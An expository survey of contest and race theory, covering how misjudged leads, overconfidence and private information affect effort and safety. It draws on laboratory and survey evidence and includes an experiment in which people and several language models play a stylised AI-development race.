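If the rival knows about the favourite's error, the error works like the advance commitment in Dixit's model. The rival cuts its effort, which is worth more to the favourite than the money the favourite wastes. An underdog benefits from the opposite error, overestimating its own cost. A player whose true cost is 2 gains 11.1 on average if it judges itself correctly, 12.5 if it is known to think its cost is 3, and 8 if it is known to think its cost is 1.5.

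Ludwig and colleagues found that moderate overconfidence can improve a player's performance relative to an unbiased rival, and even in absolute terms. In the linear lottery contest used here, only a favourite gains in absolute terms. If two players are really equal and one is known to think its cost is 0.8, its net gain falls from 25 to 24.7, while its rival's falls to 19.8.

These results require a player to know about its rival's mistake without correcting its own. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris make this assumption explicitly. In their models, each player knows that the others overrate themselves, thinks its own view is right, and knows that they disagree. Rivals may also adapt to a bias through repeated play without identifying it. In the simulations in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (2021), players meet repeatedly and adjust to what has worked, and a bias that inflates the player's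 own rewards quickly evolves to a stable level.

### A misjudged lead and safety

When players choose precautions instead of effort, a mistake about the size of a lead can change the danger to everyone. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with public information and enmity 1, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead. Suppose a team is 0.6 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead. It sets its safety at 0.2 instead of 0.6, which raises the disaster risk from 40% to 80%. The follower couldn't have overtaken it at either level, so the leader gains nothing from the extra risk.

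Now suppose a team is 0.2 ahead and thinks it is 0.6 ahead. It chooses a safety of 0.6, which is too high to hold its lead. What happens next depends on what the follower knows:

- If the follower knows about the error, it overtakes with a safety just below 0.4. The disaster risk is about 60%, compared with 80% if the leader had judged its lead correctly.
- If the follower doesn't know, it expects the leader to choose 0.2 and takes no precautions itself, as in the ordinary equilibrium. It then wins unexpectedly, and disaster is certain.

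Underrating a follower can make a race safer or much more dangerous. Overrating one makes it more dangerous in this model, unless the lead is so large that the leader takes full precautions anyway.

A team may also misjudge how careful its rival is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it "benevolent preemption" when a developer races to build artificial general intelligence because it thinks its rivals' safety work is worse than its own. Its example is Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

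In the race model, this belief can do serious harm when it is wrong. Suppose enmity is 0, so neither team minds who succeeds, and each thinks the other's precautions work only 60% as well as its own. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and chooses safety s, the follower can win with a safety of about s − 0.2, or let the leader win, which it values at 0.6s. It prefers to overtake whenever s is above 0.5. The leader therefore limits its safety to 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%, whereas two teams that trusted each other's precautions would have taken no risk.

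### When overconfidence spreads

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (journal version 2011), showed that overconfidence can take over a population, even if errors usually hurt the players that make them. In their model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each individual sees its rival's strength with some error and claims the resource if it thinks it is the stronger of the two.

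When errors of perception follow a bell curve, overconfidence wins out over underconfidence if the resource is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight, and the reverse happens below that level. In a simpler version where every error has the same size, overconfidence is the only stable outcome when the resource is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight, and mixtures of overconfident and underconfident individuals are possible when it is worth between 1/3 and 1.5 times that cost. If fighting costs the winner only a fifth of what it costs the loser, the threshold in the bell-curve version falls to about 0.45.

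Overconfidence pays because some stronger rivals are too cautious to make a claim. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a fight costs each side 50, and an individual would win a fight 40% of the time against a rival that makes a claim half the time. Claiming the resource is worth

½ · 100 + ½ · (40 − 50) = 45

An individual that makes a claim only when it thinks it is stronger gives up this gain, and some overconfidence would correct the mistake. But an individual that had accurate beliefs and calculated the expected gain would also make the claim. The model therefore shows that overconfidence can make up for a crude decision rule, not that false beliefs are better than true beliefs used well. Johnson and Fowler accept that their rule imitates a more demanding calculation, and suggest that evolution may have favoured the rule because it takes less time and effort.

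Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, object that evolutionary theories of bias must separate biased beliefs from biased outcomes, which are suboptimal. A biased belief can be part of the best way to decide. They add that evidence of biased beliefs is hard to collect because only the affected individual experiences them. Johnson, Blumstein and Fowler (2013), in *The evolution of error*, defend the view that such biases can be adaptive.

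Overconfidence also does well in related simulations. In *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), overconfident states come to outnumber unbiased and underconfident ones in a simulated world of wars. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016), Li, Szolnoki and colleagues also let players exaggerate their strength to others, and found that bluffing tends to evolve to a higher level than overconfidence.

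Johnson and Fowler found that the bias grows with uncertainty about rivals. They therefore predict the most extreme overconfidence where prizes are large and the situation is unfamiliar, as with new technologies and untested enemies. This prediction concerns which biases survive, and it doesn't imply that overconfident players make good decisions in any particular contest.

### Whether two rational sides can both be optimistic

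Many historians and political scientists explain wars by mutual optimism, meaning that both sides expect to do better by fighting than by settling. They can't both be right, since war destroys value. Scholars disagree about whether private information alone can produce such beliefs or whether at least one side must be biased.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, use a dice game to argue that private information alone is not enough to make two rivals agree to compete. Two players each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher roll wins 1 from the other and each pays a small fee. At first, playing seems like a good bet for anyone with a 4 or more. But if only those players agree, someone with a 4 can at best tie and should refuse. That leaves only players with a 5 or 6, so someone with a 5 should refuse too. Two players with a 6 would tie and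 each pay the fee, so nobody plays.

The same reasoning applies to states, since an enemy's willingness to fight is evidence that it is strong. Fey and Ramsay prove that war from mutual optimism is impossible if the two sides start from the same beliefs before receiving private information, both know when war is about to happen, and either can insist on a settlement. The result holds even if leaders ignore some bad news. It can fail if the two sides start from different beliefs and the difference isn't due to information.

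Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that one side can rarely impose peace on an enemy that prefers war, and they use a standard bargaining model instead. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and war costs each 10. The second state has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, and only it knows its strength. The first state makes a single offer, and war follows if the second refuses.

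A strong rival accepts an offer of 60 or more, and a weak one accepts 30 or more. If the first state thinks its rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, offering 60 leaves it with 40 for certain, while offering 30 gives it an average of 45. So it offers 30, and war breaks out if the rival is strong. Offering 30 is better whenever the first state puts the chance of a strong rival below 60%. Slantchev and Tarar call the first state optimistic in that case, and the second optimistic if it is strong, so war happens exactly when both are optimistic.

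However, the first state learns from a refusal that its rival is strong. It would then rather give up 60 than fight, but the model doesn't allow a second offer. Fey and Ramsay had criticised models of this kind for not letting states back out of war. The example shows that a rational state may risk war to get a better deal, but not that both sides would still choose to fight after learning from each other's behaviour.

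Fey and Ramsay (2019) later found, in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, that when either state can start a war alone, mutual optimism is never necessary for war, and even two pessimists may fight. In one example, each state is equally likely to be type A, B or C. Types A and B beat type C 65% of the time, and all other match-ups are even. Peace is worth 0.5 to each side, and war costs each 0.1.

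A state of type A or B wins 55% of the time on average, so it values war at 0.45 and would rather have peace. But if it expects rivals of types A and B to attack anyway, its own decision matters only against type C, where war is worth 0.55, so it attacks. If both states reason this way, war breaks out in eight of the nine possible match-ups. Peace is also an equilibrium, so what each side expects the other to do can matter more than how strong it thinks the other is.

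Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, describes another way both sides can be rationally optimistic. A state may fight because it cares a great deal about the issue, even if it expects to lose. Its enemy therefore can't infer strength from its willingness to fight, and can remain confident. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials had little confidence of victory but were determined enough to prefer war.

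## Laboratory contests and races

Laboratory contestants tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount, with a median excess of 72% across a broad sample of contest experiments. This overspending makes it harder to test theories about information, because changing what players know may alter how much they overspend as well as how they respond to a rival's strength.

One reason for overspending is that it reduces a player's own expected earnings only slightly. In the earlier lottery contest with a prize of 100, two equal players should each spend 25. A player that spends 43 against a rival that spends 25 expects a net gain of 20, which is 5 less than if it also spent 25. If both spend 43, each expects a net gain of only 7, but neither could raise that by more than 5 by changing its own effort alone. Players may also enjoy winning for its own sake, misjudge probabilities or make mistakes.

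### Private abilities: dropouts and overworkers

Noussair and Silver (2006), in *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, ran all-pay auctions in which each bidder knew only their own value for the prize. Bidders paid significantly more in total than the equilibrium amount. They also paid more than bidders in a similar experiment where only the winner paid, although in theory both types of auction raise the same revenue on average. Bids moved closer to equilibrium over the course of the experiment, so a short experiment may exaggerate how much experienced competitors would overspend.

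*Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* cites Noussair and Silver's experiment for the finding that only bidders with high values tend to bid too much. Values were private throughout, so the results show how far bidders depart from equilibrium but not whether they would have spent less if they had known each other's values.

Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, tested Moldovanu and Sela's theory of how to divide prize money. Average behaviour was consistent with the theory, but individual behaviour was not. The theory predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability, but weak subjects dropped out and made little or no effort, while strong ones worked harder than it predicted. Subjects spent more than the equilibrium amount when each unit of effort cost the same, and less when each unit cost more than the last.

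Müller and Schotter suggest that loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, could explain this split. Mermer (2022), in *Over-workers and Drop-Outs in Competitions*, applies this idea to an all-pay contest with private abilities. Players compare the result with what they expected, so losing badly disappoints a player who was likely to win but hardly bothers one who expected to lose.

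With a single prize worth v and a chance p of winning it, Mermer's assumptions make the contest worth

v · [p − Λ · p(1 − p)]

before subtracting the cost of effort. Λ measures the extra weight of losses. It is 0.5, for example, if losses hurt twice as much as gains please and these feelings count half as much as the prize itself. An extra percentage point of winning is then worth 1 − Λ(1 − 2p) times its ordinary value. At Λ = 0.5, that is 60% of the ordinary value for a player with a 10% chance of winning, and 140% for one with a 90% chance.

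In the earlier example with two players and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same derivation as before gives an effort of

b(v) = (1 − Λ) · v²/2 + 2Λ · v³/3

| Player's value | Effort without loss aversion | Effort at Λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 |

Total effort averages 1/3 in both columns, so an experimenter looking only at averages would see no departure from the standard theory. If Λ is above 1, the weakest players do best by exerting no effort.

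A general love of winning explains this pattern less well. If weak players enjoyed winning as much as strong ones, everyone would try harder and nobody would drop out. Mermer also cites a contest experiment by Gill and Prowse (2012), whose subjects were loss averse relative to what they expected to win. If loss aversion is the right explanation, hiding rivals' abilities does not prevent discouragement, because players who know only that they are weak already have reason to expect to lose.

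Private information can also lead players to misjudge the prize's value. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* compares all-pay contests in which the prize had the same value for everyone, a separate value for each player, or a mixture of the two. Average spending exceeded the equilibrium level in all three, and players often chose either very low or very high amounts. When the prize had a common component, they often spent more than its average value to the winner.

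Players make this mistake if they forget that winning is a sign that the prize is worth less than they expected. In the earlier example of two firms with private estimates of a drug's market, the true value is the average of the two estimates. A firm whose own estimate is 0.2 should expect a value of 0.35 before the contest, but only 0.15 if it wins, because winning means that the rival's estimate was even lower. In their results on sharing information, Kovenock and colleagues assume that firms allow for this. Firms that don't may lose money by keeping their estimates private, even though secrecy is profitable in theory.

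### Revealing rivals' costs

These experiments compare behaviour with equilibrium, but a more direct test varies what players know, as experimenters have done in lottery contests with groups of two or four. Each player received 120 points and paid for effort at their own unit cost, and the winner received another 120 points. In some contests, costs were equal and public. In others, they were unequal and public, and in the rest, each player knew only their own cost. The first part of the experiment produced 15,480 choices.

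In groups of two, players with a given cost made about the same average effort in all three conditions. Theory predicts that players who know they are equal work harder than players who know only their own cost, but the data did not show this. The similarity between the other two conditions is less surprising, because in the earlier example with evenly spread costs, two players' average effort differed by only about 0.2% between private and public information, far too little for an experiment like this to detect.

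Information made more difference in groups of four. Players with a unit cost of 1.1 or more worked harder when they knew that their rivals had the same cost than in either condition with unequal costs. Whether the unequal costs were public or private made no clear difference to their effort.

Players chose zero effort most often (26.5% of choices) in groups of four whose unequal costs were public, and least often (9.5%) in pairs whose costs were private. This fits the idea that visible inequality makes players give up, although group size also differed. Average effort was above equilibrium at every cost level in every condition.

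### Not knowing how many rivals there are

A firm may know how strong its potential rivals are but not how many of them have entered. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, studied this with 216 students at Florida State University, who stayed in the same groups of six for 41 rounds. In each round a subject could take a sure payment or enter a lottery contest for 120 points. The sure payment was 6 points in half the groups and 48 in the rest. Entrants either learned the number of entrants before choosing their effort or never learned it.

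All players had the same costs and valued the prize equally. In equilibrium, an entrant makes the same effort on average whether or not the organiser announces the number of entrants. The table covers rounds 26 to 40, when subjects had experience and entry had settled.

| Payment for staying out | Number of entrants | Share who entered | Equilibrium share | Entrants' average effort | Equilibrium effort |
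|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Announced | 57% | 77% | 35.4 | 19.9 |
| 6 | Hidden | 48% | 77% | 44.6 | 19.9 |
| 48 | Announced | 37% | 23% | 45.7 | 20.5 |
| 48 | Hidden | 36% | 23% | 28.9 | 20.5 |

When staying out paid 48, announcing the number of entrants raised their effort by more than half (p = 0.003). Average effort per subject, counting those who stayed out as zero, was about 17 points with the announcement and 10 without. When staying out paid only 6, effort was higher with the number hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant.

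Announcing the number of entrants should save effort when only one person enters, since a lone entrant wins without spending anything. But when subjects learned that they had one or two rivals, they overspent by more than this saving. When the number was hidden and staying out paid 48, an entrant had roughly an 11% chance of being alone at the observed entry rates, and effort was more restrained. Similarly, in a 2017 experiment by Boosey and colleagues, in which chance decided who took part, overspending fell when players didn't know the size of the group and had a real chance of facing nobody.

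The researchers explain the results by the joy of winning combined with regret. A subject who gives up 48 points to enter and then loses has more to regret than one who gives up 6. Mistaken beliefs about rivals' effort are a less likely cause, because subjects guessed that effort fairly accurately in the final round. Loss aversion, which the researchers measured with a separate set of gambles, did not predict entrants' effort. This counts only slightly against Mermer's explanation of dropouts, because these players were equally able and none had reason to expect defeat at the start.

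Not knowing whether there is a rival can therefore reduce effort, but in this experiment it did so by curbing overspending. The experiment can't show what happens when players know how many rivals they have but not how strong those rivals are. The organiser also awarded the prize to a lone entrant who did nothing, which many real organisers would refuse to do.

In other lottery contests, players chose whether to spend openly or in secret, and they did the vast majority of their spending in secret. They overspent by about as much as players who received feedback only on their own results. The preference for secrecy matches the theoretical result that a firm deciding on its own does better to hide its information, although that result concerns how much a firm values the prize, and these players hid how much they had spent.

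### Waiting games

Players generally overspend in laboratory contests, but wars of attrition are an exception. When experimenters ran them alongside all-pay auctions, players overspent in the auctions but gave up earlier than predicted in the wars of attrition. In a laboratory version of Fudenberg and Tirole's market, where each firm knows only its own costs, the less efficient firm usually left first, close to the predicted time.

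If players simply loved winning, we would expect too much fighting in both kinds of contest. The difference may arise because a player in a war of attrition sees its costs rise and can stop at any moment, unlike a bidder in an all-pay auction. Whatever the reason, the 72% figure is a poor guide to rivalries that last until somebody quits.

### Leaders and laggards

In a race, players also learn whether they are ahead or behind. Mermer reports that in research races run by Sbriglia and Hey (1994), players who were ahead invested more to make sure of winning, and players who fell behind dropped out. Harris and Vickers predicted this pattern for races in which everyone can see the gap.

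Laggards don't always give up, however. In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) compared two-period contests that offered a small prize in each period with ones that offered a single large prize based on both periods. The single prize produced more effort, as theory predicts, but the difference was smaller than expected.

With separate prizes, Klein and Schmutzler found a revenge effect: laggards worked harder in the second period than leaders who had made the same effort in the first. The laggards were therefore not simply people who put in less effort. With a single prize, being behind intimidated laggards instead. A deficit thus seems to discourage players mainly when it lowers their chance of winning a prize still to be awarded.

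### An AI race with human players

Players in these contests could respond to a deficit only by changing their effort. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave them a way to catch up by taking risks. They paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Each round also paid points:

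| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and ended with probability 0.2 after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points.

The winner, or each tied player, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race, while losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

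Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, choosing Unsafe 56% of the time in both treatments. A test of willingness to gamble, taken before the race, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

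At a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But the researchers added this treatment later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the treatment with a maximum risk of 60%. With controls for nationality and other characteristics, differences between the treatments were no longer statistically significant.

The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. If the player does the same, they tie and the player earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. If the maximum risk is 90%, that one round creates a 10% chance of a setback, so the player expects 99 points. If the maximum is 60%, the player expects 103. The first Unsafe round is very tempting in either case. A small cut in safety is similarly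 tempting in Armstrong and colleagues' race when two teams know they are level.

### Whether falling behind made players less safe

The experiment's main findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that players responded to their rival's last choice. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe as if the rival had also chosen Safe.

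Some of this link may arise because certain pairs are aggressive from start to finish, which would make partners' choices tend to match even if neither is reacting to the other. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each group its own baseline, the odds ratio falls to 1.3 and is no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057).

The evidence on position is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (p = 0.048). If level players chose Unsafe half the time, a player one step behind would choose it about 57% of the time, and a player one step ahead about 43%.

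But this estimate depends on how the analysis is set up. Without a control for each player's first choice, the reduction is 21% and not significant. In a simpler regression that assumes position has the same effect after every combination of choices, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this was not significant at the 5% level either. The paper's title therefore overstates its results.

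The true effect might also be larger than these estimates. Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so leaders include many people who were already inclined to choose Unsafe. This would hide some of the extra caution that a lead might bring. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from the traits of players who tend to get ahead.

A player who is behind in this race also has a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Unsafe pays more in every round, and a player who never catches up faces no setback, however many risks they have taken. The experiment therefore tests how people weigh speed against a risk that only they bear. It doesn't show how they would treat a danger shared with their rivals, like the one in the earlier safety models.

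The experiment also does not show whether a race is safer when players don't know their positions, because every player saw both players' progress, past choices, earnings and accumulated risk in every treatment. Other experiments have varied what contestants learn between the stages of a contest (Ludwig and Lünser, 2012, and Deck and Kimbrough, 2017, both cited by Boosey and colleagues), but their players decided how hard to try, not how much safety to give up. Zizzo's patent-race experiment (2002), which Fernández Domingos and Han cite as a rare earlier test of a repeated race, also lacked the accumulating risk in their experiment.

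To test the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues, an experimenter would need to assign capabilities at random and vary whether players know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. The prize would also have to depend on a disaster that hurts both sides. The race task from the 2026 experiment would work for this, since participants passed a comprehension test on it and responded to what happened during the race.

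### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compares the human players with language models that played the same race against copies of themselves. The comparison covers two models from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic, with 60 players per model.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The next table shows how often players chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk. Its human figures exclude the first round.

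| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

All three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, and this shift was much larger than in people. Claude Opus 5 shifted even more, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. People's choices depended mostly on what their rival had just done, which had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano's, and no single feature of the race predicted the model's choices well.

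People also differed far more from one another. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play, human players appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three, all with mostly Safe moves. A simulation that fills a race with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety among human competitors.

Separate races with three to five players tested how players responded to their position. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading, 30% in the middle and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time in every position.

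Adding a sentence that described the company's executive as a risk-taker reversed GPT-5-nano's pattern, so that it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues attributed this to the selection problem that also affects the human data, since a model that often chooses Unsafe will often be in the lead. The description had a much larger effect than position. In models tested with six levels of described risk-taking, going from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe.

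It is also unclear how well models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When they gave it a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice, its Unsafe rate rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed.

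Given these failures, a model's choices when it is behind can't count as a response to its position until someone has checked that it correctly identifies that it is behind. The failures don't show that the seven models in the main comparison were equally inaccurate, since none of them took the full test.

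## How people misjudge their rivals in experiments and surveys

A mistaken belief about a rival can raise or lower effort, so the direction and size of people's errors matter. Most research on overconfidence doesn't measure errors about rivals. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overestimation (thinking one's performance is better than it is), overplacement (thinking one ranks higher among others than one does), and overprecision (being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate). Only overplacement directly concerns rivals. By Moore and Healy's count, about 5% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined it, compared with 64% for overestimation, though a separate literature on "better-than-average" beliefs also covers it.

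### Entering against people who also think they are good

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, let people choose whether to enter a market where earnings depended on rank. More people entered when a test of skill decided the ranks than when chance did.

Extra entry lowers entrants' average profit. Suppose the four best entrants share 50 points and every other entrant loses 10. With nine entrants, gains and losses cancel out. With ten, entrants lose points on average, so a tenth person should enter only if they expect to rank well. According to Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, people in the skill version did expect to rank well, predicting profits for themselves and losses for the other entrants. A preference for betting on one's own skill could explain the extra entry, but not these predictions.

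Entry was also higher when people had volunteered for the experiment knowing that skilled players would earn more. They should have been more cautious, because their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this mistake reference-group neglect. For example, a player who is better than 70% of all people but competes against the top half is better than only 40% of those rivals.

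### Easy tasks and hard tasks

People sometimes underrate themselves against rivals. Students in one study gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, found that people overrate their standing on easy tasks and underrate it on hard ones. Their explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's.

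Moore and Healy turned this explanation into a model. Before a quiz, a player expects everyone to score m on average. Afterwards, the player has an impression y of their own score. An impression above m could mean that the quiz was easy, that the player did unusually well, or that the impression is wrong. Let D, A and N be the variances of these three influences: the quiz's difficulty, individual performance and error in the impression. The best estimates are then

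own score = m + (y − m) · (D + A)/(D + A + N)

rival's score = m + (y − m) · D/(D + A + N)

(For the player's own score, Moore and Healy print the weight that belongs to the rival's, which must be a slip.) The estimate for the rival moves less because only the quiz's difficulty affects both players. With m = 5, D = A = 4 and N = 2, two equal players whose impressions are right on average would believe the following:

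| Score that both really get | Player's estimate of own score | Player's estimate of rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (easy quiz) | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 5 (as expected) | 5 | 5 |
| 1 (hard quiz) | 1.8 | 3.4 |

On the easy quiz, both players underestimate their own score but still think they are ahead. On the hard quiz, both overestimate their own score but think they are behind.

Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. Before seeing the answers, the students estimated that they had scored an average of 8.64 on easy quizzes (the actual average was 8.86) and 1.50 on hard ones (actual average 0.71). As the model predicted, they overestimated how well they did compared with others on easy quizzes and underestimated it on hard ones.

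Moore and Small (2007) found that accurate information about how others performed reduces these errors. Two field studies described in Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Overestimate Their Abilities While Others Underestimate* found that people who wrongly think they are worse than average mostly misjudge others, while those who wrongly think they are better than average mostly misjudge themselves. Publishing rivals' results might therefore encourage competitors who wrongly think they are behind, but do less to correct those who wrongly think they are ahead.

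### What this implies for a difficult technology race

Suppose two equal laboratories each expect to solve a problem within a year, and neither has solved it after two. Each knows its own failures well but knows little about the other's. If they reason like the players in the model, each blames the delay partly on the problem and partly on itself, and concludes that its rival has probably got further. If the problem is easier than expected, each concludes that it is ahead.

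In this model, the error depends on how unexpected the technology's difficulty is. If everyone already knew how hard it would be, m would be low from the start, and slow progress would not make a laboratory think it was behind.

People can also believe that a burden they share with a rival hurts only them. In negotiation experiments, both buyers and sellers believed that a deadline would hurt them and help the other side. Two laboratories facing the same equipment shortage might likewise each believe that it favors the other.

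Reference-group neglect has the opposite effect, since teams choose to enter a race, often because they think they are unusually good. Theory doesn't predict which error is larger in a hard race.

### Choosing between an easy and a hard contest

Cain and colleagues gave 160 participants an easy quiz and a hard quiz, then asked each to choose one to compete on. Each group of 40 had one $45 prize and one $90 prize. The larger prize was for the hard quiz for half of the participants and for the easy quiz for the other half. Each prize was awarded by a draw, and participants who ranked higher among those competing for it got more tickets.

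Two thirds of participants chose the easy quiz, and the size of the prize made little difference. Those who chose the easy quiz had average expected winnings of $2.52, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard one. Of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have done better on the hard one.

Overplacement was too small to explain all of this. On average, people overrated their lead over others by 0.30 questions on the easy quiz and underrated it by 0.12 on the hard one, though the second figure is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. They also correctly expected the easy contest to be more crowded. Yet only 46% chose the contest that offered them higher winnings by their own estimates.

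Many participants may have chosen the quiz on which they felt competent. In *What competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma found something similar in three groups: company founders, working professionals who had considered starting a firm but didn't, and participants in an entry experiment. All three based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. A firm that reasons this way will respond less to information about its rivals than the equilibrium models assume.

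### Poker and chess players forecast their own results

Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, surveyed players before two poker tournaments in California and a chess tournament in Portugal. They asked poker players to predict what percentage of participants would be eliminated before them, and chess players to make a similar forecast of their standing. Accurate forecasts earned up to $10 or $20 in poker and €10 in chess.

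| Tournament | Forecasts analysed | Average overestimate, in percentile points | Variation in results that forecasts explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, March 2004 | 122 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| Poker, May 2004 | 116 | 7.1 | 0.7% |
| Chess, July 2005 | 60 | 7.0 | 39% |

The chess players had much better information, because most had an official rating based on past results and the organisers posted the ratings at the entrance. Their forecasts were far more informative than the poker players', but their average bias was about the same as in the second poker tournament. This bias was small compared with individual errors, since a typical chess player's forecast was off by about 22 percentile points in either direction. Stronger players made smaller errors, even allowing for experience.

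Park and Santos-Pinto also offered players a choice of bets on their own rank. In the second poker tournament, 48 of 140 players chose the bet that paid $20 for finishing in the top tenth, and six of them won it. The researchers set the payouts so that a player with no idea where they would finish could expect $2 from any bet, the same as the sure payment on offer. Players who enjoy a long shot could therefore have chosen the $20 bet without overrating themselves, which weakens the result as evidence of overconfidence.

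Other researchers have found less bias. When Clark and Friesen (2008) asked people to forecast their relative performance on two laboratory tasks, participants overrated themselves in three of twelve sessions and underrated themselves in two. The other seven sessions showed no clear bias.

### Whether rational people would look overconfident too

Benoît and Dubra (2011) objected that most people can rationally believe they are probably better than average. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and have a 10% chance of an accident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 40% chance. Drivers don't know at first which kind they are. After a year, 75% of them have had no accident, and each of these should put the chance of being careful at 60%. A survey would then find that three quarters of drivers think they are probably in the better half, even though all of them have reasoned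 correctly.

Drivers who had an accident should put their chance of being careful at 20%, but the average across all drivers is still 50%. A better test is therefore to ask people for probabilities or expected ranks and compare the average answer with the truth. This test can still mislead if everyone finds the task easier than expected, or everyone finds it harder. In Moore and Healy's model, for example, rational players all overestimate how they rank against others on an unexpectedly easy quiz.

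The forecasts in Park and Santos-Pinto's study avoid the first problem because they are expected ranks, and the average forecast was too high in all three tournaments. The chess players had a good idea of how many participants had lower ratings, but they gave this information less weight than rational updating requires, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) designed two experiments to test whether people who rank themselves highly against others could be doing so rationally. On easy quizzes, participants placed themselves higher than a rational population with a good understanding of the quizzes could have. Some overplacement, or ranking oneself too high, is therefore a real error, but surveys that only count how many people call themselves above average can't show how much of it is.

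### Confidence and attack in wargames

Overconfidence is also associated with aggression in simulated conflicts. *Dead Certain* (2012), by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, describes wargames whose results they published in 2006, in which people on networked computers played leaders in a dispute. Men, but not women, overrated their chance of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. But the experimenters did not assign confidence at random, so some other trait may have made some players both confident and aggressive.

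In the 2012 study, 130 men at a Californian university decided how they would respond, as US president, to a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. For each, they chose whether to make concessions, negotiate or use force, then rated their policy's chance of success from 0 to 10. Those who gave higher ratings chose more aggressive policies.

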